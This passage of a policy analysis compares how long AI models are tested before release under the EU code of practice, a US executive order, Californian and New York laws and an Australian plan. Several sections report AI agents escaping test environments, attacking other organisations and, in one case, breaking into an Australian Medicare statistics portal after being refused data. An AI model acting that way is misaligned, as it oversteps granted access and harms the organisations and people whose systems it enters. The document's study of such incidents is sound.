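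Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must evaluate it, partly by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to the European Commission, a developer must also notify the Commission when it learns that a model will fall under these rules. The developer doesn't have to wait for a reply, so the notice doesn't start a review period.

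The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to meet these duties. Under the code, companies should complete a full risk assessment before release and go ahead only if the risks are acceptable. Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether it has met them.

A company must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report on the model by the day of release. It can send the full report up to 15 business days later if it provides an interim one and the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith. Officials may therefore not see the full evidence until three weeks after the public starts using the model.

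### What the twenty days cover

Appendix 3.4 of the code lists what evaluators need, including access to the model, computing power, staff, and enough time to design or adapt their tests, fix errors, run the tests and analyse the results. As an example, it says that "a period of at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and evaluation methods.

The words "at least" suggest a minimum, but "for example" and "most" leave room for exceptions. The appendix also says that the right amount of time depends on the risk and on how new the method is. A company could therefore argue that a test which evaluators have already run on five earlier models needs only a few days, and evaluators could argue that a new kind of test needs two months.

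The twenty days apply to a company's own evaluators as well as to outsiders. Under Appendix 3.5, companies should bring in independent evaluators and give them adequate time, as described in Appendix 3.4. A company can do without outsiders if the new model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process. It has to show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher on relevant tests, which would be difficult for most new flagship models. It can also do without them if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. The code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days, which is separate from the time allowed for testing.

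Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer of Plover, finishes the model on Monday 1 March and evaluators start work that day. With no public holidays, their twenty working days end on Friday 26 March, and Larkfield can release Plover the following Monday, about a month earlier than under a sixty-day minimum. But the twenty days include time spent designing the tests. If the evaluators had done that in February, using an unfinished version of Plover, Larkfield could release it in mid-March and still claim to have given them twenty days. The guideline is therefore more like an access window with a recommended minimum length than a minimum testing period.

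### Signing the code or complying another way

By 1 August 2025, 26 companies had signed the code, according to Kroet (2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the twenty-day example. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list. Most of the smaller signatories probably don't make models capable enough for the safety chapter to apply.

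The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Companies that don't sign have to show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Signatories also have some freedom, because the drafters wrote that alternative methods deserve recognition if they are more efficient and at least as safe. But this passage is in the code's introductory recitals and gives no procedure for departing from Appendix 3.4.

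Following the code doesn't conclusively prove compliance with the Act either. A company could allow twenty days and still break the law if its tests were poor, or allow ten and comply if its tests were good enough.

### The Commission's first requests

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to reduce risks (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

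The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on the requests on 26 August.

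One set of questions covered safety, including independent evaluations, so the answers could show how long outsiders had to test each model. The Commission hasn't named the companies that received these questions. The other set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for details. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this request as the first test of enforcement. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information.

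A longer testing period wouldn't have prevented these escapes, because they happened during testing. It might have given the models more opportunities to escape. A country that lengthens testing also needs rules on how securely companies run the tests. The AI Act may offer little help here, because it exempts some research. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess risks during their internal research.

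The threat of a fine might persuade a company to test for longer. A company with a turnover of €20 billion, for example, could face a fine of up to €600 million. Extending an evaluation from three business days to twenty would delay its release by about 24 days. If the company lost a tenth of its revenue during the delay, waiting would cost about €130 million. Waiting would save money if the company otherwise expected at least a 22% chance of the maximum fine. But the Commission can't fine a company merely for ignoring an example in a voluntary code. It would have to show that the shorter evaluation fell below what the Act requires.

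The Commission needs people who can judge an evaluation. The code's drafters recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. They noted that Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no law to enforce, had recruited leading experts by paying much more than governments usually do. In September 2026 the Commission said it was building secure test environments to examine models itself.

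### What the 2022 forecast implied about time

When Siegmann and Anderljung forecast a Brussels effect for AI in August 2022, the draft Act had no special rules for the most capable models. They focused on high-risk systems, which they put at 5–15% of the EU's AI market. They thought companies were particularly likely to apply the European rules outside the EU for medical devices and some software for managing workers. They also expected other governments to copy parts of the Act, either because those governments saw it as a good model or because the EU promoted it through trade and international bodies. They thought China was more likely to copy it than the United States was.

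The forecast of company-led following is based largely on the cost of making two versions of a product, which is high if the developer has to make a fundamental change early in development.

They made no forecast about testing time, but their reasoning can be extended to it. If evaluators find a fault in Plover and Larkfield corrects it, Larkfield would rather sell the corrected version worldwide than also maintain the faulty one. But Larkfield can wait twenty working days in Europe without creating a second version, so improvements that come from European testing should spread more easily than the delay does.

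### How long evaluators had before and after the code

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects public statements about how long outsiders had to test models before release. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen checked only some of the entries. Most entries quote the developers' own reports or those of METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own.

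| Model | Release | Evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work, starting four weeks before release |
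| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The two figures for o3 and o4-mini come from OpenAI and METR respectively. They agree if OpenAI counted working days.

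GPT-5 came closest to the guideline. METR received its first version of the model on 10 July 2025, the day the Commission published the code, and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. METR therefore had exactly twenty business days before the release, counting 10 July. OpenAI could have planned this, since developers had commented on drafts of the code. But METR already had preliminary results by 1 August. Three months after releasing GPT-5, OpenAI gave METR only two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so if OpenAI was following the guideline with GPT-5, it soon stopped.

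The code doesn't seem to have lengthened evaluations generally. All five evaluations listed after GPT-5 were shorter than the three weeks METR had with o3 and o4-mini before the code. Some earlier tests lasted much longer. Outside testers began work on OpenAI's GPT-4o about two and a half months before its release in May 2024, although each tester may have had access for only part of that time.

Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take significant time. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Appendix 3.4 counts the design of tests as part of the evaluation, so it seems to have been written to prevent this kind of time shortage.

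These records don't prove that any company broke the code. The companies' own evaluators may have had twenty days or more, and many companies don't publish how long outside evaluators had. The entries also end in April 2026, four months before the Commission could fine anyone.

The figure has had more success among people who evaluate AI or compare its developers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested soon after publication that the safety chapter might shape what people worldwide expect of developers. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, says that "at least 20 business days are often necessary" for substantially new systems. That number may come from the code or from evaluators' own experience. Future of Life Institute (2025) assessed eight developers, including Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, against Appendices 3.4 and 3.5. Evaluators can therefore cite the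 guideline to developers that never signed the code.

### One launch date or two

AI companies can release a product later in Europe than elsewhere. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the EU in July 2023, almost four months after opening it in Britain and the United States. In the meantime, it dealt with questions from the Irish data-protection regulator. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation.

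There is no sign that a company has done the same to complete twenty days of testing. The entries in miclchen's list give one launch date for each model, and the short evaluations came before that date. To meet a twenty-day requirement for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic would have had to start the British evaluation earlier, delay the launch everywhere or delay it only in Europe. It did none of these, at least for that evaluation. The guideline has been too weak to show whether companies would treat Europe as a separate market under a binding rule.

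Even a binding rule might not do much to separate European launch dates from those elsewhere. Twenty working days is a short delay, and a developer can use some of it to prepare the launch. A staggered launch would also annoy European customers and multinational companies that want the same model in all their offices. A developer might find it easier to wait four weeks everywhere than to stagger the launch, but would be less willing to wait six months.

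### What Asian governments copied

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect in January 2026. It puts extra duties on "high-impact" AI in areas such as healthcare, hiring and lending, a category that closely resembles the EU's high-risk one. It also requires developers of models above a computing threshold to identify and reduce risks. Both ideas could have come from the EU, which had adopted its Act earlier in 2024. The Korean law doesn't set a testing period, and couldn't have taken one from a code that the Commission published seven months after the law passed.

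Japan's law of May 2025 also came before the code. It mainly promotes the development and use of AI, has no fines, and doesn't sort systems into European-style risk categories. So Japan doesn't count as a follower on either point.

Vietnam is a better test because it passed its AI law in December 2025, five months after the code was published. The law sorts AI systems by risk and requires an assessment of high-risk ones before use, much as the EU does, but it doesn't adopt the twenty-working-day guideline. Vietnam has few frontier model developers, so it had little reason to regulate how long they test.

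Siegmann and Anderljung were therefore partly right about other countries modelling their laws on the EU's. The EU's risk categories have influenced at least two Asian laws, but none of these governments copied the testing guideline. The guideline is easy to overlook because it is an example in the appendix of a voluntary code, while the categories are in a published law that a parliament can easily borrow from. The United States has since set a voluntary window of its own at thirty days rather than twenty working days.

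### Postponing the rules on high-risk systems

The EU has also delayed the part of the Act that Siegmann and Anderljung expected to spread most. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, or August 2027 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The amendments also tightened the Act by banning, from December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

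The postponement makes the EU's example less useful to other governments, which will have to wait at least another sixteen months to see what the high-risk rules cost and whether they prevent harm. Companies also have less reason to build products that meet the rules, so fewer such products will reach other markets. South Korea's law took effect before the European rules it resembles, although the South Korean government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Korean companies can now cite the EU's delay when they ask for more time.

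How much damage this does depends partly on why the EU delayed. The Commission said the technical standards that companies need in order to comply weren't ready. Another government could conclude that it should write the standards before setting a date. But the Commission also wanted to reduce the burden on business, and a government that already doubted the rules might take the delay as a sign that the EU had changed its mind about them.

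The Omnibus didn't postpone the duties of general-purpose model developers or change the twenty-working-day guideline. Outside pressure could still weaken enforcement. Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, while civil-society groups have urged European leaders to enforce the Act in full, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). If the Commission ruled that a three-day outside evaluation was too short to satisfy Article 55, developers would have a much stronger reason to allow the full twenty working days.

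## The United States' voluntary thirty-day window and the state laws

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act's binding duties on developers. Instead, in June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government access to some of their models for up to thirty days before sharing them with other partners. The White House has not disclosed the details of these reviews, so it is hard to tell how many of the thirty days officials use. California and New York have binding laws that require developers to describe their testing but don't set how long it must last.

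### From ninety days to thirty

American officials were already testing unreleased models before the order. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The day before those three companies joined, the press reported that Anthropic's Mythos, a model with advanced hacking skills, had prompted the administration to consider a compulsory review.

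Some officials publicly compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", but Tech Policy Press notes that the draft order circulated in May expressly ruled out licensing, as the final order does. The administration had therefore dropped the idea of requiring approval before the argument over the number of days became public.

On 19 May the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director briefed companies on the draft. The Information reported that developers would share their models "up to 90 days" before public release, which is a maximum, while SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote "at least 90 days", which is a minimum. The Washington lobbying firm BGR compared the draft with the signed text, and its *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) also gives "up to 90 days", so the maximum is more likely. Even a minimum would have bound only the developers that chose to take part.

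Some AI companies wanted fourteen days, according to a CNN report cited in ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*. Gizmodo reports that Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders urged Trump to sign the order and called for more oversight of "potentially dangerous" models. Trump postponed the signing on 21 May, hours before the planned announcement. He told reporters he didn't like certain aspects of the order and, according to CyberScoop, worried that it could hurt American companies competing with China. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had reportedly opposed it, while OpenAI supported it.

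The version Trump signed on 2 June allows up to thirty days. Politico, quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), called this the industry's latest victory against heavier oversight. The companies that asked for fourteen days got nearly four-fifths of the reduction they wanted. The order gives no reason for choosing thirty days, whereas the drug regulators who settled on nine months for dog studies had at least examined past cases.

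### What the order allows

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials sixty days to prepare a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early.

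The government's access lasts "for a period of up to 30 days" before the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners. There is no minimum. Suppose the NSA decides that Plover, Larkfield's imaginary model, is covered. If Larkfield finishes Plover on 1 March and gives officials the full thirty days, partners get it on 31 March. Larkfield can also give officials less time or stay out of the framework.

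The law firm Fenwick notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the public may wait longer than thirty days, because a general release typically comes after the partners have had the model. If Larkfield's partners have Plover to themselves for two weeks, the public gets it on 14 April, 44 days after Larkfield finished it. The partners may spend those two weeks fixing their own software and never test whether Plover is safe to release.

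Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) emphasises that the order gives officials no power to stop a launch. Section 3(c) also states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The window is therefore weaker than the FDA's sixty-day review period of 1938.

The rest of the order suggests that the window is mainly meant to give defenders a head start. It directs agencies to strengthen government networks, to help hospitals, banks and local utilities obtain security tools, and to set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and distributes the repairs. Officials who have Plover for a month can use it to find weaknesses before criminals can. The right length depends on how quickly testers work and how quickly people repair their systems. If the NSA needs ten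 days to find a flaw, thirty days is enough for hospitals that take two weeks to install the repair, but not for hospitals that take six.

The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking wouldn't be covered. CAISI can still test such a model under its separate agreements. The May draft did not include the Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of, among the agencies to be consulted on the framework. BGR lists the department's addition as one of two notable changes in the final version, along with the change in the number of days.

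Other countries may gain from the window without adopting one. If the clearinghouse publishes a repair for a widely used program, a hospital in Lisbon can install it too. In the two-country game, this is part of the safety benefit that a country gets from its neighbour's testing. But foreign users gain nothing when American officials keep a flaw secret or repair it only on their own networks.

### Reviews under a framework nobody outside can read

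Officials began limiting model releases before they had finished the framework. In late June the administration asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. The company called the limited preview a "short-term step" in a statement quoted by The National (2026).

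Anthropic had meanwhile withdrawn access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a directive from the Commerce Department. By mid-July, Constantin (2026) was reporting in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration dictated which companies could use new models from both developers. The order rules out licensing, but the administration's requests and directives had some of the effects of a licence.

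The administration met its own 1 August deadline for the framework. A White House official confirmed this two days later without describing the contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House then showed the framework to selected companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the text. They argued that secrecy favours the largest developers, because the White House had mostly left smaller and open-source companies out of the preview. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

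OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a model reviewed after the framework was ready. Altman confirmed the review in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), saying that it was voluntary but that "we of course did it." He called it productive but didn't say how long it took.

Astra's release date is also little help in judging whether the government's review delayed the model. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, but its *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes this to the company's own work on safeguards against misuse and unauthorised actions. Without dates for the review, an outsider can't tell whether officials tested Astra during those weeks without adding to the delay, or found a problem that OpenAI then spent the weeks fixing.

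This secrecy makes the American window hard for other countries to follow. A foreign government can copy "up to 30 days" from the order, but not the threshold for covered models, the tests, or what happens when officials find a danger. It can't learn from the results either. CAISI, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Some of this secrecy is justified, since a detailed report on Plover's hacking skills could help attackers. But that doesn't justify hiding the length of a review, which would tell an attacker very little.

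### American testers first

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing unreleased models well before Trump signed the order. The American policy has since reduced its access. In September the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report described in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The models were Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which all launched on 22 September.

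Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior American official as saying that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". If so, officials have reviewed many more models than the public record shows. AISI tested Astra before its release, which fits the policy if the Americans went first. AISI didn't get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 at all. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to that model at its release.

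The wording of the order may partly explain the policy. If a foreign institute counts as one of the "other trusted partners", its turn comes after the government's thirty days. But the order describes those partners as a way to protect critical infrastructure, and it doesn't mention foreign testers.

Testing takes longer when governments take turns than when they test at the same time. Suppose Plover is ready on Monday 1 March and Larkfield plans a public launch on 14 April. If British evaluators start on the first day, they have 32 working days. If they have to wait for American officials to use the full thirty days, they have ten. To give them twenty working days, the period the EU's code suggests for most evaluations, Larkfield would have to delay the launch by two weeks. Recent practice suggests that developers would shorten the test instead, since AISI had only three working days with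 Claude Opus 4.6.

The American official argues that the United States should secure its own systems first. That's a fair reason to keep a dangerous model from the general public, but it's weaker when applied to a friendly government's testers. Britain's AISI has about eight times CAISI's yearly budget of $10 million. If its testers are as well equipped as that implies, making them wait may leave faults undiscovered that would harm Americans too.

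A British spokesperson said publicly that no country can tackle these risks alone and that AISI would keep working with the United States while building its own scientific understanding. Privately, British officials told the Financial Times that Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 pointed to a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. A government in this position could require early access before a model is sold in its country, but the threat works only if the country is willing to go without the model. Britain's market is much smaller than the EU's, so a developer might accept losing those sales.

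The American government also wasn't presenting its review as an example to copy. Axios reports that G20 technology ministers, meeting in early September, heard two days of American advice on AI, and that many nodded when Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, warned them against being left behind. Altman told Axios at the same meeting that working closely with safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would become more important. The White House request that kept his company's next models from the British institute became public within the month.

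### Calls for compulsory review

According to ITPro, the conservative leaders who wrote to Trump in May, whom it describes as Republican politicians, wanted potentially dangerous models to require government approval. If approval were required, a thirty-day limit on the officials' decision would be a review clock, and Congress would have to decide, as it did for drugs, whether a model could be released if officials missed the deadline.

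Congress has passed neither kind of law for AI. Some members have drafted bills to give the government's testing centre a permanent legal basis, which it still lacked in May. Altman told Axios that he had expected Congress to create a basic framework after he first testified in 2023. He blames the speed of the technology, which he says makes it hard to regulate the right things without slowing innovation.

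Companies object to a long review mainly because it would delay releases, and their release schedules give some support to that objection. OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6 in late June and released Astra in early September. A ninety-day review of Astra before its release would have had to start in early June, before GPT-5.6 was out. OpenAI would have had to either hand over an unfinished model that could still change a good deal or release Astra later. A thirty-day review fits this schedule more easily, especially if the developer uses the time to prepare the launch.

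Trump's objection was about China. Suppose the best Chinese model appears six months after the best American one. For customers, a ninety-day wait before release would cut that lead by half, and a thirty-day wait would cut it by a sixth. But the wait needn't interrupt research, because Larkfield can keep training its next model while officials examine Plover. American agencies and partners can also use Plover in the meantime. The objection is strongest for ordinary commercial customers, who might switch to a Chinese open-source model and not come back.

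Other critics fear that an administration would use reviews to reward its friends and punish its enemies. They have some evidence from the testing centre, which hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director in April and pushed him out after four days. The Washington Post, cited by Tom's Hardware, reported that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic. The Pentagon was then in a dispute with the company over military uses of its models and had declared it a supply-chain risk. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff now report informally to an office of the White House.

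OpenAI's experience is evidence against the simplest version of this charge. The company faced restrictions on GPT-5.6 even though it had supported the order, and a source told Axios that the government was treating all models of that calibre the same way. Some people also think that the testers could get more money and attention if they were brought closer to Trump.

Political misuse is still possible when the review is voluntary, and may be more likely. The 1962 amendments entitled a company to a hearing if the FDA refused its drug. Executive Order 14409 gives developers no enforceable rights, and a developer that objects to an informal request has no formal decision to challenge. It can refuse the request, but Fenwick notes that the government is an important customer for many of these companies. A licence with published criteria would give officials more power over a launch but less freedom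 to treat companies differently.

Compulsory review would also need more testers. CAISSI's first director of the year lasted days, the second lasted a few months, and the agency has had no permanent leader since. Good tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, take a lot of work. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that checking only whether an agent had booked the right flight could miss a serious mistake made along the way, so evaluators have to examine every step. An understaffed ninety-day review might find no more than a well-staffed thirty-day one.

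### The White House Accord

In September, after reports that AI systems had escaped their developers' control, Trump asked companies to police themselves. The resulting White House Accord, signed on 29 September, is also voluntary. On 3 December, administration officials met six signatories: Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates they agreed on.

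By 31 December 2026, each company was to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it would check that its models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, it was to have minimum internal standards, and a board committee was to meet to review compliance.

These deadlines are for setting up controls, and none sets a minimum time for testing a model. Larkfield could meet every deadline and still release Plover the day it finished the model. The Accord does at least address escapes during testing, which a longer wait before release wouldn't prevent. But in November the administration still hadn't said how it would monitor the companies. A company that hires its own auditor can also usually replace that auditor. Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asked what role remains for government testing if companies are encouraged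 to evaluate themselves or choose their own evaluators.

### California, New York and one national market

States can offer less than Congress can, but their laws are binding. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and describes any part outside evaluators played.

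The report is due by the time of release, so the law sets no waiting period. Larkfield could finish a weekend of tests on Monday morning, publish an honest report and release Plover immediately. But Larkfield's own framework could create one. If it promises twenty working days of outside testing and Larkfield allows only five, Larkfield has broken the law. This gives a cautious company a reason to make vague promises. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also small, since a company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in less than half an hour.

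New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California's bill became law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, as passed in June 2025 | New York, as later amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report a serious safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
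| Ban on release | None | If the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Minimum testing period | None | None | None |

New York therefore decided to regulate on its own but took much of its final text from California. New York's legislature voted first, but developers have to comply with California's law first, since SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and the RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Hochul presented the common approach as an advantage because the two states would share one benchmark while the federal government did nothing.

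New York strengthened some of what it copied. It kept the shorter deadline for reporting incidents and created an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. But it dropped the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, the provision closest to a pass-or-fail standard. The ban might have had an effect far outside New York. A developer that runs Plover on its own servers could block users in the state, but it would lose Manhattan's banks and law firms as customers, so it might prefer to fix the model for everyone.

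American states are well placed to follow one another because they share a language, a legal tradition and most of their AI companies. California's law also made New York's easier to comply with, since a developer that has written a safety framework for one state can reuse most of it in the other. However, New York had less need for its own law because its residents could already read the Californian reports for free. It passed one anyway, but most of its rules added little to what developers already had to do.

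The federal government may stop other states from following. The Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A bipartisan draft in Congress would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws. A state that wanted to turn developers' promises into a fixed minimum testing period would have to consider whether its law would last long enough for another state to copy it.

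## Australia, China and the attempts at a joint rule

Australia plans to make independent evaluation of frontier models compulsory, which goes further than the voluntary American thirty-day window and EU code of practice, but it hasn't proposed a minimum testing period. China has required companies to test and register public AI services since 2023, but doesn't set how long the tests must last. Governments have also tried to agree on a joint testing rule, but haven't settled on a number of days.

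### An OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. After it failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, it broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The Australian Computer Society's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from government emails. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company didn't email the Australian government until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email, partly because it went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent read patients' records.

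The model was still in training at the time of the breach, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). As with that year's other escapes, a minimum testing period before release wouldn't have prevented the breach, but the government might have learned of it weeks earlier if incident reporting had been mandatory.

Ministers had started on new AI rules before the breach gave them a strong argument for doing so. The government announced its plan for national AI standards in July, and parliament set up a committee on AI in August, both before OpenAI had told anyone in Canberra about the breach. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had already said in 2023 that "voluntary commitments are good but will not be meaningful without more accountability", in a statement printed in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety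 testing*. The breach probably influenced the plan's contents, especially on reporting, more than the decision to have one.

### Six duties and no testing time

The Australian government announced its plan on 10 November. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Piper Alderman, lists six duties for any frontier AI company operating in Australia. Each company would have to keep its models secure, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish a safety framework, and adapt when the government updates its standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". ACS reported the same day that Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations. The government expects to introduce a bill in 2027.

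Ministers haven't said which companies the law would cover, how long an evaluation would last, or whether a company would have to wait for the result before releasing a model. Larkfield might satisfy such a law by letting the institute examine Plover a month after launch.

The parliamentary committee published its final report, with 46 recommendations, in late November. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with "employee-like access" to their systems and activities. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had suggested the same kind of access in September. The committee seems to have borrowed this idea from a company rather than from another country's law.

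Evaluators inside Larkfield could study Plover for months before it was finished and might notice an escape during training, so they would need less time at the end than outsiders who first saw the model on 1 March. But their access doesn't guarantee them any time with the final version. If Larkfield retrained Plover on 28 February and released it the next day, the evaluators would have watched its whole development but had almost no time to test the version that was released.

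The plan also needs people who can do this work. Prins Ralson, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, asked where they were in the plan and how anyone would know they were capable.

Australian ministers don't present any of this as following another country. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called Australia "a first mover in this space". When he mentioned foreign events, he cited the American midterm elections as evidence that voters wanted AI companies to earn public consent. *AI in Australia's interests*, by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, calls their framework "world-leading" and promises to do it "the Australian way".

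That is hard to reconcile with the list of duties. Those on security, risks and incidents are already in the EU's AI Act, and the published safety framework is already in Californian law. The close resemblance suggests foreign influence, although a government that started from the same dangers might have reached a similar list. The committee was more open about such influence, and recommended alignment with international standards where appropriate. Compulsory independent evaluation is the part of the plan Australia could most fairly call its own.

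### What a country without a leading developer can demand

Australia has no leading AI developer of its own. It can require foreign developers to follow its rules if they want to sell there, but its market is small. Suppose Larkfield earns $20 billion a year, including $400 million from Australia, and loses a tenth of its revenue in a market for as long as a launch there is delayed. A sixty-day wait in Australia alone would cost it about $7 million, while waiting everywhere would cost about $330 million. Leaving Australia would cost $400 million a year. Larkfield would therefore delay Plover in Australia and release it everywhere else on the first day. Australia could protect itself from an untested model, but it couldn't expect its rule to spread.

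The government hopes to gain influence by attracting companies to train their models in Australia, which has plenty of land and renewable energy. OpenAI is already involved in building a large data centre outside Sydney. In October the committee advised that companies training new models in the country should have to give security agencies early access to them, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

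This gives Australia the most influence over a company that has already built a data centre there, because abandoning it would be expensive. Before construction, the same condition could send the company elsewhere. In Bradford's terms, training can move to another country, unlike customers. Companies already regard Australia's copyright rules as one reason not to train there, so the government would be adding a second burden while trying to attract them.

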